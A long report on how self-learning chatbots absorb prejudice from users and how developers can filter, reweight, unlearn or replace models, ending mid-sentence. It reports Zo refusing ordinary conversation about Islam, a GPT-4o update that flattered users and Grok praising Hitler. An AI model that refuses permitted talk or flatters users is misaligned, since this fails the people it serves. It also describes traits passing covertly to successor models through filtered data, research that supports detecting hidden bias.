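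Jin and colleagues found that filtering the data for quality was essential. One filter discarded any rewrite that scored lower than the original answer. But the score measured how well an answer suited the user's profile. If a landlord's profile included a preference for frank warnings about Muslim tenants, a rewrite containing such warnings could score higher than the original. Users' complaints can also be a bad signal. *WildReward* (2026), which trains a reward model on the same collection, describes users who complain when a model has correctly refused a sensitive request.

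Companies tell the public more about consent than about how they choose which users and messages to learn from. OpenAI, Anthropic and X explain whether chats and ratings may be used for training and how to opt out. Letting users opt out doesn't filter out prejudice, because prejudiced users can stay opted in. It could even reduce the influence of minorities, if people who worry about revealing their religion or sexual orientation opt out more often than others.

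### When filters remove minorities' own words

A classifier that flags hateful text also flags some harmless text, and it does so more often for some groups than for others. In *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) applied four methods for reducing toxic language to GPT-2. They measured the effect with perplexity, which is e to the power of the average −ln p penalty and is higher when the model gives the text a lower probability.

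One method uses a toxicity classifier to adjust the model's internal numbers while it writes. It multiplied the model's perplexity by 2.1 on harmless tweets in "White-Aligned English" (the paper's name for the variety associated with white Americans) and by 4.3 on harmless tweets containing words such as "gay" or "Muslim". The original model's perplexity was about three times as high on African American English as on White-Aligned English. The strongest setting of another method raised this ratio to about 400.

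Crowdworkers found the treated models less toxic than ordinary GPT-2 but worse at continuing a text, especially when the text was in African American English. All the treated models changed the subject more often when the prompt was in this dialect.

Xu, Pathak and colleagues trace the problem to the labels. Crowdworkers who don't know African American English often mistake it for toxic language. Much abuse also targets minorities, so the word "Muslim" appears in many toxic comments, and a classifier can learn to treat the word itself as a sign of toxicity.

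Filtering the training data has a similar drawback. *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021) found that detoxified models lost more of their ability to predict African American English than White-Aligned English. But people rated text from a model trained on filtered data as less toxic, particularly after prompts in African American English.

Removing a user after one flagged message turns a small difference in these errors per message into a large difference per person. One filtered version of the data that Xu, Ju and colleagues released keeps only conversations in which the user never triggered the safety classifier. Suppose, using invented error rates, that a classifier wrongly flags 2% of most people's harmless messages but 10% of harmless messages in African American English. A conversation with BlenderBot 3 contained about 11 human messages on average. If the errors are independent,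 the chance of at least one false flag in a conversation of that length is 20% for most users and 69% for those who write in the dialect.

Reclaimed words cause the same trouble. Goizueta Business School's *Is AI Censoring Us?* reports a study of 2,751 Twitter users, 1,224 of whom described themselves as LGBTQ+. After Twitter moved to AI moderation early in the pandemic, the LGBTQ+ users' use of reclaimed words such as "queer" fell by 27%. The pandemic could also have changed how people wrote, so moderation may not explain the whole decline. If moderation explains much of the decline, a chatbot trained on later tweets would learn from fewer friendly uses of these words and a larger share of hostile ones.

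### Zo, the chatbot that avoided Islam

Blocking topics can make a chatbot treat religious groups differently, as happened with Zo, Microsoft's successor to Tay. Quartz's *Microsoft’s politically correct chatbot is even worse than its racist one* describes more than a year of conversations with Zo, ending in July 2018. When the reporter wrote "I get bullied sometimes", Zo replied sympathetically and asked what had happened. When the reporter wrote "I get bullied sometimes for being Muslim", Zo answered that it had no interest in chatting about religion. It dismissed a mention of a bar mitzvah but chatted normally about going to church.

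Zo's block treated a Muslim teenager worse than a Christian one, which is discrimination even though the block expressed no stereotype and was not meant to harm Muslims. The block probably prevented some trolling, but it also failed at least once. According to Entrepreneur's *Microsoft's 'Zo' Chatbot Picked Up Some Offensive Habits*, Zo called the Qur'an "very violent".

The problem persisted with newer methods. UC San Diego's *Cleaning up Online Bots' Act-- and Speech* (2022) describes a language model that learned to avoid text a deliberately toxic model was likely to produce. This reduced toxic language by up to 23%, but the model also avoided discussing under-represented groups, because those groups come up so often in hate speech.

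Xu, Ju and colleagues ran into the same trade-off with a small BlenderBot model and found a promising fix. They first trained the model to answer unsafe messages with a stock reply, saying that the subject seemed sensitive and asking to talk about something else. In the most adversarial conversations, the share of safe replies rose from 60% to 99%. But the model's quality score fell from 90% to 40%, because it also gave the stock reply in harmless conversations. They then varied the stock replies and added harmless conversations in which a stock reply was the wrong answer. Quality returned to 90%, and safety stayed above 99%.

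For Zo, the equivalent would have been examples in which someone mentions a bar mitzvah and changing the subject is the wrong response. But the BlenderBot scores came from automatic classifiers, so the repair could still fail where those classifiers mistake a minority's language for abuse. Xu, Pathak and colleagues recommend improving the labels by giving annotators better instructions and labelling schemes, though this costs more. They also mention training methods that compensate for biased labels, but in 2021 these were far from perfect. A developer can at least run a filter on harmless messages from different groups and compare how many it removes from each.

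Lauren Kunze, chief executive of the chatbot hosting company Pandorabots, told Quartz that its chatbots can remember details within one conversation, but that a human supervisor must approve anything they retain for use with all users. She says that trolls from 4chan tried several times to corrupt the company's chatbot Mitsuku and failed. Human approval should work well for a short list of new facts, but reading whole conversations takes much longer. At 30 seconds each, BlenderBot 3's 353,000 conversations would take one person about a year and a half of full-time work to read, and the large commercial chatbots have far more.

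### Counting some ratings more than others

A developer can also keep every rating and change how much each one counts. The developer could aim for the best result on average, for a particular group or for each person, or for a compromise that guards against very bad results. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a review of the statistics of preference tuning, treats the choice among these goals as an open question.

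Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, give each rater a trust value a, which the system learns along with the rewards:

P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a × (r(A) − r(B))))

If A's reward is higher by 1, a rater with a trust of 1 should choose A 73% of the time. At zero trust the probability is 50%, so the rating contains no information. At a trust of −1 it is 27%, so the system treats the rater's choice as evidence for the other answer. This lets it learn even from a troll who always picks the worse answer.

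This worked well in simulated robot tasks, which have correct answers. It could do serious harm in the earlier example of the wedding joke, because raters from the minority would disagree with everyone else so often that the system might give them negative trust and count their objections as votes for the joke.

Hosseini and colleagues note that the formula fits the ratings equally well if the signs of all the rewards and all the trust values are reversed, so the ratings can't show which side is right. The method assumes that most raters are reliable, which is false when most of them share a prejudice.

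Another approach calculates the training penalty separately for each group and then protects the group that the system serves worst. *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (2024) trains a model to minimise

(1 − χ) × average penalty across groups + χ × penalty of the worst-served group

The penalty is the one used in direct preference optimisation, and χ ranges from 0 to 1. A high χ protects the worst-served group but can worsen the average result. The average can weight groups equally or by size.

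The same idea can apply to the share of users who like each answer. In the wedding example, the minority makes up 5% of users. Sixty percent of the majority and 5% of the minority like the stereotyped joke, and half of each group likes the neutral answer.

| How the developer counts | Stereotyped joke | Neutral answer |
|---|---|---|
| Every user equally | 57.25% | 50% |
| Each group equally | 32.5% | 50% |
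| Only the worst-served group | 5% | 50% |
| 80% all users, 20% the worst-served group | 46.8% | 50% |

Three of the four rules select the neutral answer. A 14% weight on the worst-served group is enough for the mixed rule to select it. The majority loses little because half of its members like the neutral answer.

But the result depends on who counts as a group. Suppose another 5% of users are bigots, of whom 95% like the joke and only 2% like the neutral answer. If they count as a group, the joke's lowest approval rate is 5%, among the minority, and the neutral answer's is 2%, among the bigots. A rule that protects the worst-served group therefore favors the joke. Weighting the three groups equally also favors the joke, by 53% to 34%.

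Extra weight also gives people a reason to rate dishonestly. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) cites a finding that ordinary preference tuning works like a Borda count, an election in which an option earns a point each time a voter ranks a rival below it. Voters can help their favourite by ranking its strongest competitor last, even if they like that competitor. People who prefer the joke could rank the neutral answer last for this reason, and a troll detector that looks for hateful text would not flag their ratings.

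### Written principles

To keep a system from learning prejudices that many users share, a developer can write down what it must not do, however users rate its answers. Anthropic described one such method, constitutional AI, in 2022. A language model criticises and revises its own answers according to a list of written principles. A model then compares pairs of answers and picks the one that better fits a principle. These choices replace people's judgments about harm in training the reward model.

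A principle overrides ratings only if the developer gives it enough weight. Suppose a principle against stereotyping religious groups subtracts 5 points from the wedding joke's score of 57.25%. At 52.25%, the joke still scores higher than the neutral answer, which has 50%. Subtracting 10 points puts the joke behind, but training may still not eliminate it. The result depends on β, the setting that keeps the new model close to the old one. If the old model told the joke 10% of the time, the new one tells it about 8% of the time with β at 0.1 and 3% with β at 0.02. In Meta's experience with hearts, including a separate safety reward in the training was not enough to keep safety scores from falling.

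A stricter design first rejects every answer that breaks a principle, then uses ratings to choose among the rest. The joke's popularity would no longer matter. Users could still influence tone, length and much else, which is what most of them want their ratings to do.

Either design needs a judge that can detect violations. A model can easily detect that a joke mocks a religious wedding, but it may not flag advice that suggests a larger deposit for Yusuf, particularly if the judge has the same covert stereotypes as the chatbot. Because the unfairness is visible only when applicants are compared, the developer could have the judge compare the advice for Yusuf with the advice for an otherwise identical applicant named Peter.

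### Who decides what is unacceptable?

Even a technical decision about data quality can change what counts as harmful. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that many ratings don't express a real opinion, because people make up answers on the spot or understand the question differently. When they removed the most inconsistent raters, the majority verdict on whether something was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts, and the average rating moved by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. Removing such raters may well give a truer picture of people's opinions, but it doesn't filter out raters who are consistently prejudiced.

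The people a message is about usually know best whether it demeans them. They could report the stereotypes they face, as LGBTQ+ people did for the WinoQueer test, and label examples. A developer could then give their judgment priority on that subject. This would help with reclaimed words and with insults that crowdworkers don't recognise.

Weighting the ratings wouldn't settle every disagreement. Members of a group disagree with each other. For example, some gay people dislike the word "queer" no matter who uses it. A religious group may also want to exclude criticism of its doctrines, which isn't the same as prejudice against its members. And no weighting can satisfy both the believers who sincerely object to an answer that treats same-sex marriage as ordinary and the many gay users who would object to an answer that doesn't.

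At present, it is mostly the developer who chooses which users and messages a system learns from. A reasonable rule would separate disagreement with a belief or practice from claims that a group's members are inferior, dangerous or less deserving of a service. The developer could then filter out those claims, however popular they are. Some cases would still be hard to decide, but if the rule were published, outsiders could argue about it and test whether the system follows it. Users of Microsoft's chatbot Zo had no such rule to consult, and Microsoft declined to comment when Quartz asked why "bar mitzvah" set off a negative response.

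## Removing a stereotype the model has already learned

Filters and written rules affect what a system learns next, but they don't remove a stereotype already in the model's weights. A developer who finds one has to either make the model unlearn it or replace the model.

### Why a stereotype isn't a record

Suppose someone asks a company to delete their phone number. The company can find and remove every copy in its training data, then train a new model. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* points out that the new model might still produce the number, because it has learned from other numbers what phone numbers look like.

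A stereotype is hard to find in the data. A model might pick up the idea that Muslim tenants pay late from one landlord's remark, a few hundred complaints that mention a tenant's name, and some old jokes, most of which never state the idea. Removal methods work on individual pieces of data, and *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* explains that they can't target a pattern the model has drawn from many of them. For example, deleting the official pictures of Spiderman leaves pictures of people in Spiderman Halloween costumes, while deleting everything about spiders, comic books and the colours red and blue removes far more than Spiderman. A developer who deleted only the messages that call Muslims bad tenants would likewise miss most of the pattern, and deleting every message about Muslims would also remove what the chatbot needs to explain Ramadan.

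A model also needs some knowledge of prejudice. It has to know a stereotype to recognise it in a landlord's question or to help a student write about it. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Biases in Language Models via Bias Unlearning*, therefore don't try to make a model forget particular words. For any neutral word w, and two prompts that differ only in the group they mention, they aim for

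P(w after the prompt about group A) = P(w after the prompt about group B)

Somebody has to decide which words are neutral, meaning that they should be equally likely whichever group a text is about. "Late" should be equally likely after "The Muslim tenant paid the rent" and "The Christian tenant paid the rent". But a model that assigned "mosque" the same probability in stories about Muslims and Christians would be less accurate without being fairer.

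### Training again without the data

Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019) define unlearning strictly in *Machine Unlearning*. Training involves chance, so the same data can produce many different models. A method unlearns a message if training on the message and then applying the method gives the same distribution of models as never training on the message.

Retraining from scratch without the message meets this definition automatically. It gives the strongest guarantee of any method, but the developer has to throw away all the earlier training, which is often too expensive for today's largest models. The guarantee also covers only the messages that somebody identified and deleted, so the new model can still learn the same stereotype from the rest.

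Bourtoule and colleagues designed a cheaper method called SISA, short for sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated training:

1. Split the training data into shards, with each message in only one shard.
2. Train a separate model on each shard, adding the data slice by slice and saving the weights before each new slice.
3. Combine the models' answers, for instance by majority vote.
4. To delete a message, return to the weights saved before its slice and retrain only that shard's model from there.

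The tests used 20 shards of 50 slices each. On a set of purchase records, SISA handled eight deletions 4.63 times as fast as retraining from scratch, and accuracy fell by less than 2 percentage points. On ImageNet, a much harder set of pictures, SISA handled 39 deletions only 1.36 times as fast as retraining. The share of pictures with the right label among the top five guesses fell by 19.45 points, but starting from a model already trained on other data reduced that drop to about 2 points.

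SISA suits one person's deletion request better than it suits a stereotype. If n unwanted messages are spread at random over 20 shards, the average number of shards to retrain is

20 × (1 − 0.95ⁿ)

Deleting one message affects one of the 20 shards, deleting eight affects 6.7 on average, and deleting a hundred affects 19.9, at which point the developer might as well retrain the whole model. Bourtoule and colleagues suggest grouping the data that people are most likely to want deleted. A developer could put messages from new accounts in the same few shards, which would help against trolls but not against a prejudice that long-standing users share. The developer also has to set up the shards before training, and *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* notes that nobody can add them to an existing model such as Llama 3 405B.

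### Changing the weights directly

Most methods called unlearning adjust the existing model's weights. They take far less computation than retraining, but they don't guarantee that the stereotype is gone.

The most common one, gradient ascent, runs ordinary training backwards, raising the penalty −ln p on texts the developer wants the model to forget. The penalty has no upper limit, so the method keeps pushing after the unwanted sentence has become very unlikely, and this can ruin the model's language. Negative preference optimisation (NPO) weakens the push as it succeeds. Its formula simplifies to

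penalty = (2/β) × average of ln(1 + (new probability ÷ old probability)^β)

With β at 1, NPO's updates are at first as strong as gradient ascent's. Once the sentence's probability has fallen to a tenth of its original value, they are 18% as strong, and at a hundredth they are 2% as strong.

Liu and colleagues built NPO into a method called BiasUnlearn, which minimises

α₁ × forgetting penalty + α₂ × retention penalty + α₃ × KL penalty

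The forgetting penalty is the NPO formula, applied mostly to stereotyped sentences. The retention penalty is the ordinary training penalty on sentences that contradict the stereotypes, and the KL penalty keeps the model close to the original on unrelated text. The α values set the weight of each penalty. If the scores for some type of bias start to reverse, the method swaps the two sets of sentences for that type. The retention penalty proved essential in a test on GPT-2, where the model preferred a sensible sentence to an irrelevant one 93% of the time with it and 58% without it.

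Another approach trains a bad model on purpose and moves the original in the opposite direction. Dige, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Social Biases in Language Models through Unlearning*, trained a copy of a model on biased sentences and then calculated

task vector = weights of the biased copy − original weights

new weights = original weights − λ × task vector

If the biased training raises a weight from 0.50 to 0.60 and λ is 0.6, the new weight is 0.44. The developer can try several values of λ without training again. But the subtraction also removes some of the other things the copy learned from the biased sentences, such as the style and topics of angry online comments.

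Dige and colleagues also tested partitioned contrastive gradient unlearning (PCGU), which changes only selected weights. It uses questions with no right answer. In one, a man and a woman were late for a board meeting, and the model has to say which of them was the secretary. The method divides the weights into groups and calculates two gradients for each group: the change that would make "the woman" more likely and the change that would make "the man" more likely. It assumes that the bias sits where these two gradients differ most. For the chosen share k of the groups, it then sets

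new weights = old weights − step size × gradient for the stereotyped answer

Choosing k was awkward. With Llama 2, the bias fell when k rose from 20% to 25%, increased slightly at 30%, and then fell steeply.

### Results on social bias

The usual paired tests are CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet. Both measure how often a model gives the more stereotyped sentence in a pair the higher probability, and the ideal score is 50%. Liu and colleagues compared BiasUnlearn with several older methods, including BiasEdit, which also edits a model's weights.

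| Method and model | Test | Score before | Score after | Loss of ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCGU, Llama 2 7B | CrowS-Pairs | 66.7% | 61.3% | Perplexity rose from 8.79 to 10.80 |
| Task vector, Llama 2 7B | CrowS-Pairs | 66.7% | 58.8% | Perplexity rose from 8.79 to 8.89 |
| BiasEdit, Llama 3 8B | StereoSet | 67.7% | 45.2% | Language score fell by 14 to 26 points |
| BiasUnlearn, Llama 3 8B | StereoSet | 67.7% | 51.7% | Language score fell by 0.4 to 1.4 points |
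| BiasUnlearn, Mistral 7B | StereoSet | 65.2% | 49.9% | Language score fell by 0.4 to 1.4 points |

The last column gives ranges for Llama 3 and Mistral because the paper seems to have swapped the two models' losses. The paper calculates its combined scores from its other scores, and the combined scores are correct only if the two losses are switched.

BiasUnlearn reduced stereotyping about both race and religion. In Llama 3, the StereoSet score fell from 65.2% to 52.5% for race and from 64.7% to 50.0% for religion. On CrowS-Pairs, which Liu and colleagues had not used for training, the score for religion fell from 74.3% to 52.4%. A chat version of Llama 3 did almost as well on a conversation test after unlearning, scoring 7.68 compared with 7.83 before.

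But a score of 50% is an average, so a model that always chose the stereotype about Muslims and never the one about Hindus would get 50% if the test contained equal numbers of both. Liu and colleagues also acknowledge that many ethnicities and religions are missing from the datasets. StereoSet covers only gender, occupation, race and religion, so it is of little use to a developer trying to reduce homophobia.

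The correction can also go too far. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) tested an unlearning method that shifts a model's internal representations. Before unlearning, Mistral 7B chose the stereotype in 60.8% of StereoSet items and its opposite in 31.4%. Afterward, it chose the stereotype in 36.6% and the opposite in 53.5%. The same method lowered Zephyr 7B's stereotype rate only from 52.7% to 47.7%. The paper counts a higher share of anti-stereotypes as less bias, but a model that predicts every Muslim tenant will pay early is still basing its predictions on people's group.

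In another experiment, Liu and colleagues added the weight changes that had removed bias from a basic model to its chat version. For Llama 3, this lowered the chat version's StereoSet score from 66.0% to 50.8%. They infer, optimistically, that stereotypes form during the first, largest stage of training, and that anything later built on an unbiased model will be essentially unbiased too.

The experiment supports the first part better than the second. The chat models had finished their training before the correction, so nobody tested what happens if a corrected model goes on to learn from prejudiced users. *RobustDebias* (Gandhi, Singh and Hegde, 2026) describes evidence that ordinary further training often amplifies social biases in the new data. That work used BERT, an older kind of language model, but the finding fits a self-learning system better than the optimistic conclusion does.

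### Erasing a concept from internal representations

Concept erasure edits a model's hidden states, the lists of numbers it produces as it processes a text, so that they no longer reveal something, such as the religion of the person in the text. *LEACE* (2023) presents the best-known method, least-squares concept erasure. For a list x, it calculates

new x = x − W⁺ P W (x − average x)

W rescales the numbers so that they vary equally and independently of each other. P picks out the part correlated with religion, and W⁺ reverses the rescaling. The formula then subtracts that part from the original list.

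Afterwards, the average list is the same for every religion. A linear classifier is a program that multiplies each number by a fixed weight and adds up the results. *LEACE* proves that making the averages equal is both necessary and sufficient to stop every such program from predicting religion better than it could by ignoring the numbers. The method makes the smallest edit that achieves this, and it is quick because it needs only averages and correlations.

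However, the guarantee covers only linear calculations. Suppose one number in the list is always 0 in texts about Christians, and is −1 or 1 equally often in texts about Muslims. The averages are equal, so LEACE doesn't change the number, but a program that checks whether it is 0 can tell the texts apart every time. Language models can also do nonlinear calculations, so they could use such a difference.

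*LEACE* tests the method on a program that predicts people's occupations from BERT's representations of short biographies. Erasing gender from the representations reduced the gap between how well the program recognised women's and men's occupations from 0.198 to 0.084, and lowered accuracy from 79.3% to 77.3%. Retraining the program on the erased representations raised accuracy to 78.1%, but it also widened the gap to 0.158, undoing about two thirds of the reduction.

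*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) offers a possible explanation. LEACE makes the averages equal across everyone, but they can still differ among people with the same occupation. The paper proves that if the erased attribute is statistically associated with the task, no method can equalise both kinds of average without destroying all the linear information about the task. Its main example is a model that has to detect collapsed lungs in chest X-rays without revealing whether the patient has a chest tube, which is much more common in patients with that diagnosis. LEACE made the diagnosis less accurate, yet the tube was still detectable among patients with the same diagnosis. The paper's own version of LEACE erases the attribute separately within each diagnosis. This recovers most of the lost accuracy, but the tube can still be partly predicted from the diagnosis. Erasing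 religion from a chatbot that recommends restaurants would involve the same trade-off, because religion is associated with diet.

Erasing a concept throughout a model can make its predictions much worse. In *LEACE*, erasing parts of speech, such as noun and verb, from every layer of LLaMA 7B raised its prediction error from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text, while erasing random directions had no effect. Erasing religion would probably do less damage, because predicting text depends more on grammar than on religion. But the method erases the whole concept, and the developer only wants to remove the prejudice.

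### How a debiased model can stay biased

In 2019 researchers already had methods that seemed to remove gender bias from word embeddings, the lists of numbers that older language programs used for single words. The methods measured a word's bias as

word · (he − she)

A word's score is positive if the word is closer to "he" and negative if it is closer to "she". One method adjusted words like "nurse" until their score was zero.

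In *Lipstick on a Pig*, Gonen and Goldberg (2019) showed that most of the bias remained after the correction. They used a program to sort the 1,000 words with the strongest original bias into two clusters, without giving it any information about gender. The clusters matched the original bias of 99.9% of the words before the correction and 92.5% after it. A classifier trained on some of the corrected words predicted the original bias of others with 88.9% accuracy, compared with 98.3% before the correction. "Nurse" was no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but it was still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher".

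The same thing could happen with newer methods, since a stereotype about Muslims can attach to first names, neighbourhoods or ways of speaking. A model might score 50% on StereoSet and still suggest a larger deposit for Yusuf. This is plausible because GPT-3.5 still had covert stereotypes after training on human feedback.

*Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* concludes more broadly that unlearning can help in limited ways but can't provide general control over a model's behaviour. Researchers usually judge unlearning by a model's outputs, but a model can contain information that a particular set of questions doesn't bring out. A user can also put unlearned information back into the context, and the model may then behave as if it had never unlearned it. A landlord does this unintentionally if their saved notes say that Muslim tenants pay late. Unlearning also can't control what people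 do with harmless answers. A landlord could ask which first names are common among Muslims, get an accurate list, and use it to reject applicants.

An association that survives in a self-learning system's weights matters even if it no longer affects the system's outputs. The system gets new training and new kinds of question all the time, and either could bring the association out again. Judging by outputs alone is reasonable for a model that never changes and faces predictable questions. With such a model, Yusuf has no reason to care what survives in the weights if he gets the same advice as an otherwise identical applicant named Peter.

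A good test would therefore use questions that differ from those in the unlearning data, including some that imply the group without naming it. The developer would also check whether a classifier can still find the stereotype in the model's internal numbers, and repeat the whole test after the next round of training. Ideally, the developer would compare the result with a model that never saw the prejudiced messages. Training that second model is practical when it is small, but for a large model it takes as much computation as the retraining the developer was trying to avoid.

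### Suppressed content can return

*Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) reviews evidence that content a model seemed to have forgotten can reappear after further training, even on harmless text. *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026) attributes this to knowledge that remains in the model after unlearning. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) compares several methods, and all those that adjusted an existing model were less resistant to relearning than retraining without the data to be forgotten.

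These studies mostly tested facts and passages of text, so they don't show how quickly a stereotype would return. But a self-learning system normally keeps training, so a developer shouldn't assume that one treatment will last.

*Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (2026) found that later training undid the effects of every method it tested. It also found a partial remedy: a developer who controls the weights can reapply the same correction after each round of training with little compute. This should work for a company that updates its own chatbot, as long as it keeps testing whether the old correction still fits the new model. *Not All Change Is Damage* (2026) addresses the harder problem of keeping content forgotten while a model continues to learn new tasks.

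### Replacing the model with a successor

A developer could replace a prejudiced model instead of repairing it. The developer would have the old model generate many answers, filter out anything prejudiced, and train a new model on the rest. The new model should have the old model's skills without its prejudice.

The filter is a weak point because it would probably miss prejudiced advice that looks harmless on its own, such as asking Yusuf for a larger deposit. That advice would then stay in the data and pass the prejudice on. *Understanding and Mitigating Bias Inheritance in LLM-based Data Augmentation on Downstream Tasks* (2025) calls this bias inheritance.

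A successor can also inherit traits from text that has nothing to do with them. Cloud and colleagues named this subliminal learning in 2025. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes their experiment. The researchers told a "teacher" model to be obsessed with cats, for example, and had it continue sequences of numbers. They then trained a "student" model on the numbers, which contained no mention of cats. The student sometimes showed a preference for cats too, and the effect appeared reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models.

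Cloud and colleagues attributed this to the teacher and student starting from the same weights. The change that gives a teacher a preference for cats also slightly alters the numbers it writes. When a student with the same starting weights learns to imitate those numbers, its weights change in a similar direction, so it picks up some of the preference too. A filter that checks the meaning of the numbers can't detect this, because they contain no reference to cats.

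Researchers disagree about how general subliminal learning is. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* argues that it results from low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a form of training that saves compute by adjusting only a small set of added weights. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found it in a small model even when they trained all the weights. They also found it, though much more weakly, between models with different starting weights. They measured it by counting the student models that named the teacher's favourite animal with a higher probability than any student in a control group did.

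| Teacher and student (Pythia models) | Students above every control | Median increase among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, training data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights and order | 19% | 0.8 points |

A developer who wants a successor without the stereotype should therefore start from a different model. This lowers the risk but does not remove it, since the largest increase in the last row was 61 points.

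Tang and colleagues also made artificial sequences that copied only how often the teacher used each number. In Pythia models, these sequences produced 40% to 92% of the original effect. Small shifts in how often numbers appear across thousands of examples can therefore transmit the trait, and a person reading the examples one by one would see nothing wrong.

In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested whether repeatedly replacing a model would remove a trait. They trained a Qwen model to express a love of owls, had it generate numbers, and kept only the outputs without words. They then trained a fresh copy of the original model on those outputs, and repeated this for ten generations. The first owl model mentioned owls in every answer about animals. The next generation did so in 55.6% of answers and the tenth in 21.1%, while the original model never did.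 Vo and colleagues picked two of their three starting models because those models' outputs passed the filter unusually often, so the trait may typically fade faster.

The researchers also found that a test can miss the trait. When they removed the model's standard instructions, the tenth-generation models stopped mentioning owls completely, but their internal numbers were still shifted in the owl-loving direction on every question. A company that tested its successor model under the wrong instructions would have concluded that it didn't have the trait.

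Testing a model's successor only for the old stereotype may not be enough. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that a student model can pick up a related trait instead of its teacher model's own. By analogy, if a model was prejudiced against Muslims, developers should also test its successor for prejudice against Arabs and immigrants.

Most of this evidence concerns preferences for particular animals, which are simpler than stereotypes. But *Hidden Threat in Synthetic Data* (Cho, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found that social biases, including one against Muslims, can also pass to student models through filtered data. A successor trained on text from people, or from an unrelated model that has passed the same bias tests, would be safer. It would also cost more, because the developer would need another source for the skills that the old model could have taught.

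### Matching the repair to the route

The right repair depends on how the users' content entered the system.

| Route | What the developer can delete | What needs retraining | What brings the stereotype back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words used for training | The messages, but only from future training data | The model, from weights saved before it saw them | New messages like the old ones |
| Ratings and reactions | The ratings, in the same way | The reward model first, then the chatbot | Users who still like the same answers |
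| Search and memory | The posts or notes themselves | Nothing, unless they were also training data | New posts, or a user who repeats the remark |

Retraining a language model works best when the developer knows which messages taught it the stereotype and when they arrived, as with a sudden attack by trolls. If the model had the stereotype before any user wrote to it, deleting users' messages won't help. A method like BiasUnlearn is then more realistic, along with repeated tests for stereotypes about groups that the method's data leave out.

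Developers who train a chatbot on user ratings can easily overlook the reward model. If they remove a stereotype from the chatbot but keep a reward model that favours it, the next round of training will teach the chatbot the same stereotype again. If most users honestly prefer the stereotyped answer, the developers also have to change how the ratings count in training.

Deletion can work as people imagine it only when the model learned the stereotype through search or memory. Even then, the developer has to find any notes derived from the first one, such as a note that a landlord prefers strict terms for "higher-risk" tenants. Telling the model to ignore prejudice in its context is a poor substitute for deletion. *Bias after Prompting* (2025) tested several such instructions, and none consistently stopped models from carrying their biases into their answers.

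The toy model of the feedback loop shows how much depends on the users. Suppose again that half of each round's data is fresh, that 5% of the fresh data carries a stereotype, and that the loop multiplies the chatbot's own share by 1.2. The chatbot's share has settled at 6.25%. The developer can make the chatbot unlearn the stereotype completely, filter the fresh data so that only 1% carries it, or do both.

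| What the developer does | After 1 round | After 3 rounds | After 5 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlearns the stereotype once | 2.5% | 4.9% | 5.8% |
| Filters the fresh data from now on | 4.3% | 2.3% | 1.6% |
| Both | 0.5% | 1.0% | 1.2% |

Unlearning works better at first, but filtering works better by the third round, and after five rounds the effect of the perfect removal is almost gone. The toy model exaggerates the speed of both changes because it assumes each version learns only from its latest data. Real models keep much of what they learned earlier, so an old stereotype would fade more slowly with filtering, which is a reason to unlearn it as well.

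## Release tests, rollback and legal duties for systems that keep learning

No filter catches every prejudice, and a stereotype that a developer has removed can return in the next round of training. Developers therefore also need a routine for detecting when an update has made a system more prejudiced and undoing that update before the system learns from people's reactions to it. EU law will soon require a similar routine for some systems, but not for most chatbots.

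### A release cycle that limits the damage

A sensible routine has five steps:

1. Save the current version before changing anything.
2. Test the new version on prompts about each group, and compare it with both the last version and an older one that never changes.
3. Release it to a small share of users.
4. Watch complaints and repeat the bias tests as the share grows.
5. Stop the release or roll back if any measure crosses a limit chosen beforehand.

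The older version is there to reveal small increases that add up over many updates.

A copy saved for rollback has to contain more than the model's weights. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) recommends regular snapshots of an agent's tools, memory and rules, because without them a provider can't tell a real change in behaviour from random variation. A chatbot's developer should also save the instructions and the reward model. Restoring old weights alone wouldn't have fixed Grok in July 2025, because the fault lay mainly in its instructions.

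Rolling back also leaves the faulty version's conversations in the logs. If that version ran for a week, the logs include a week of its answers and people's ratings of them. The developer has to keep these out of the training data, because the restored system could otherwise learn the same fault from them in the next round of training.

Developers should set the limit before they see an update's test results, because people who have worked on an update for weeks will find reasons to excuse a bad result. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets makers of medical software plan changes in advance. According to *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* (2026), FDA guidance recommends that they record, but not implement, any change that fails its acceptance criteria. *The Harness as the Only Mutable Surface* (2026) presents a similar gate for AI agents that handle credit applications, where the agent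 may change only the instructions and tools around the model. The gate let through no faulty changes, though the paper calls this a weak test.

### What developers have promised

In April 2025, after withdrawing a GPT-4o update that flattered users, OpenAI said it would let behaviour problems block a release even when user tests looked good, and would add a trial phase with volunteers. Both changes address what went wrong, since the people who tried the update had liked it.

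xAI's record shows how little a promise can be worth. In May 2025, after Grok had brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations, the company promised stricter review of changes to Grok's instructions and a monitoring team working around the clock. Less than two months later, the update that had Grok praising Hitler stayed live for 16 hours.

The 2025 system cards for OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude 4 include results on BBQ, a set of questions that test whether a model guesses answers based on a person's social group. Many developers publish less. But a single score at release can't show whether a bias is rising from update to update, and a small rise is hard to detect.

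### How many prompts a test needs

Suppose the old version gives stereotyped answers to 2% of test prompts and the new one to 3%. A standard formula gives the number of prompts each version needs:

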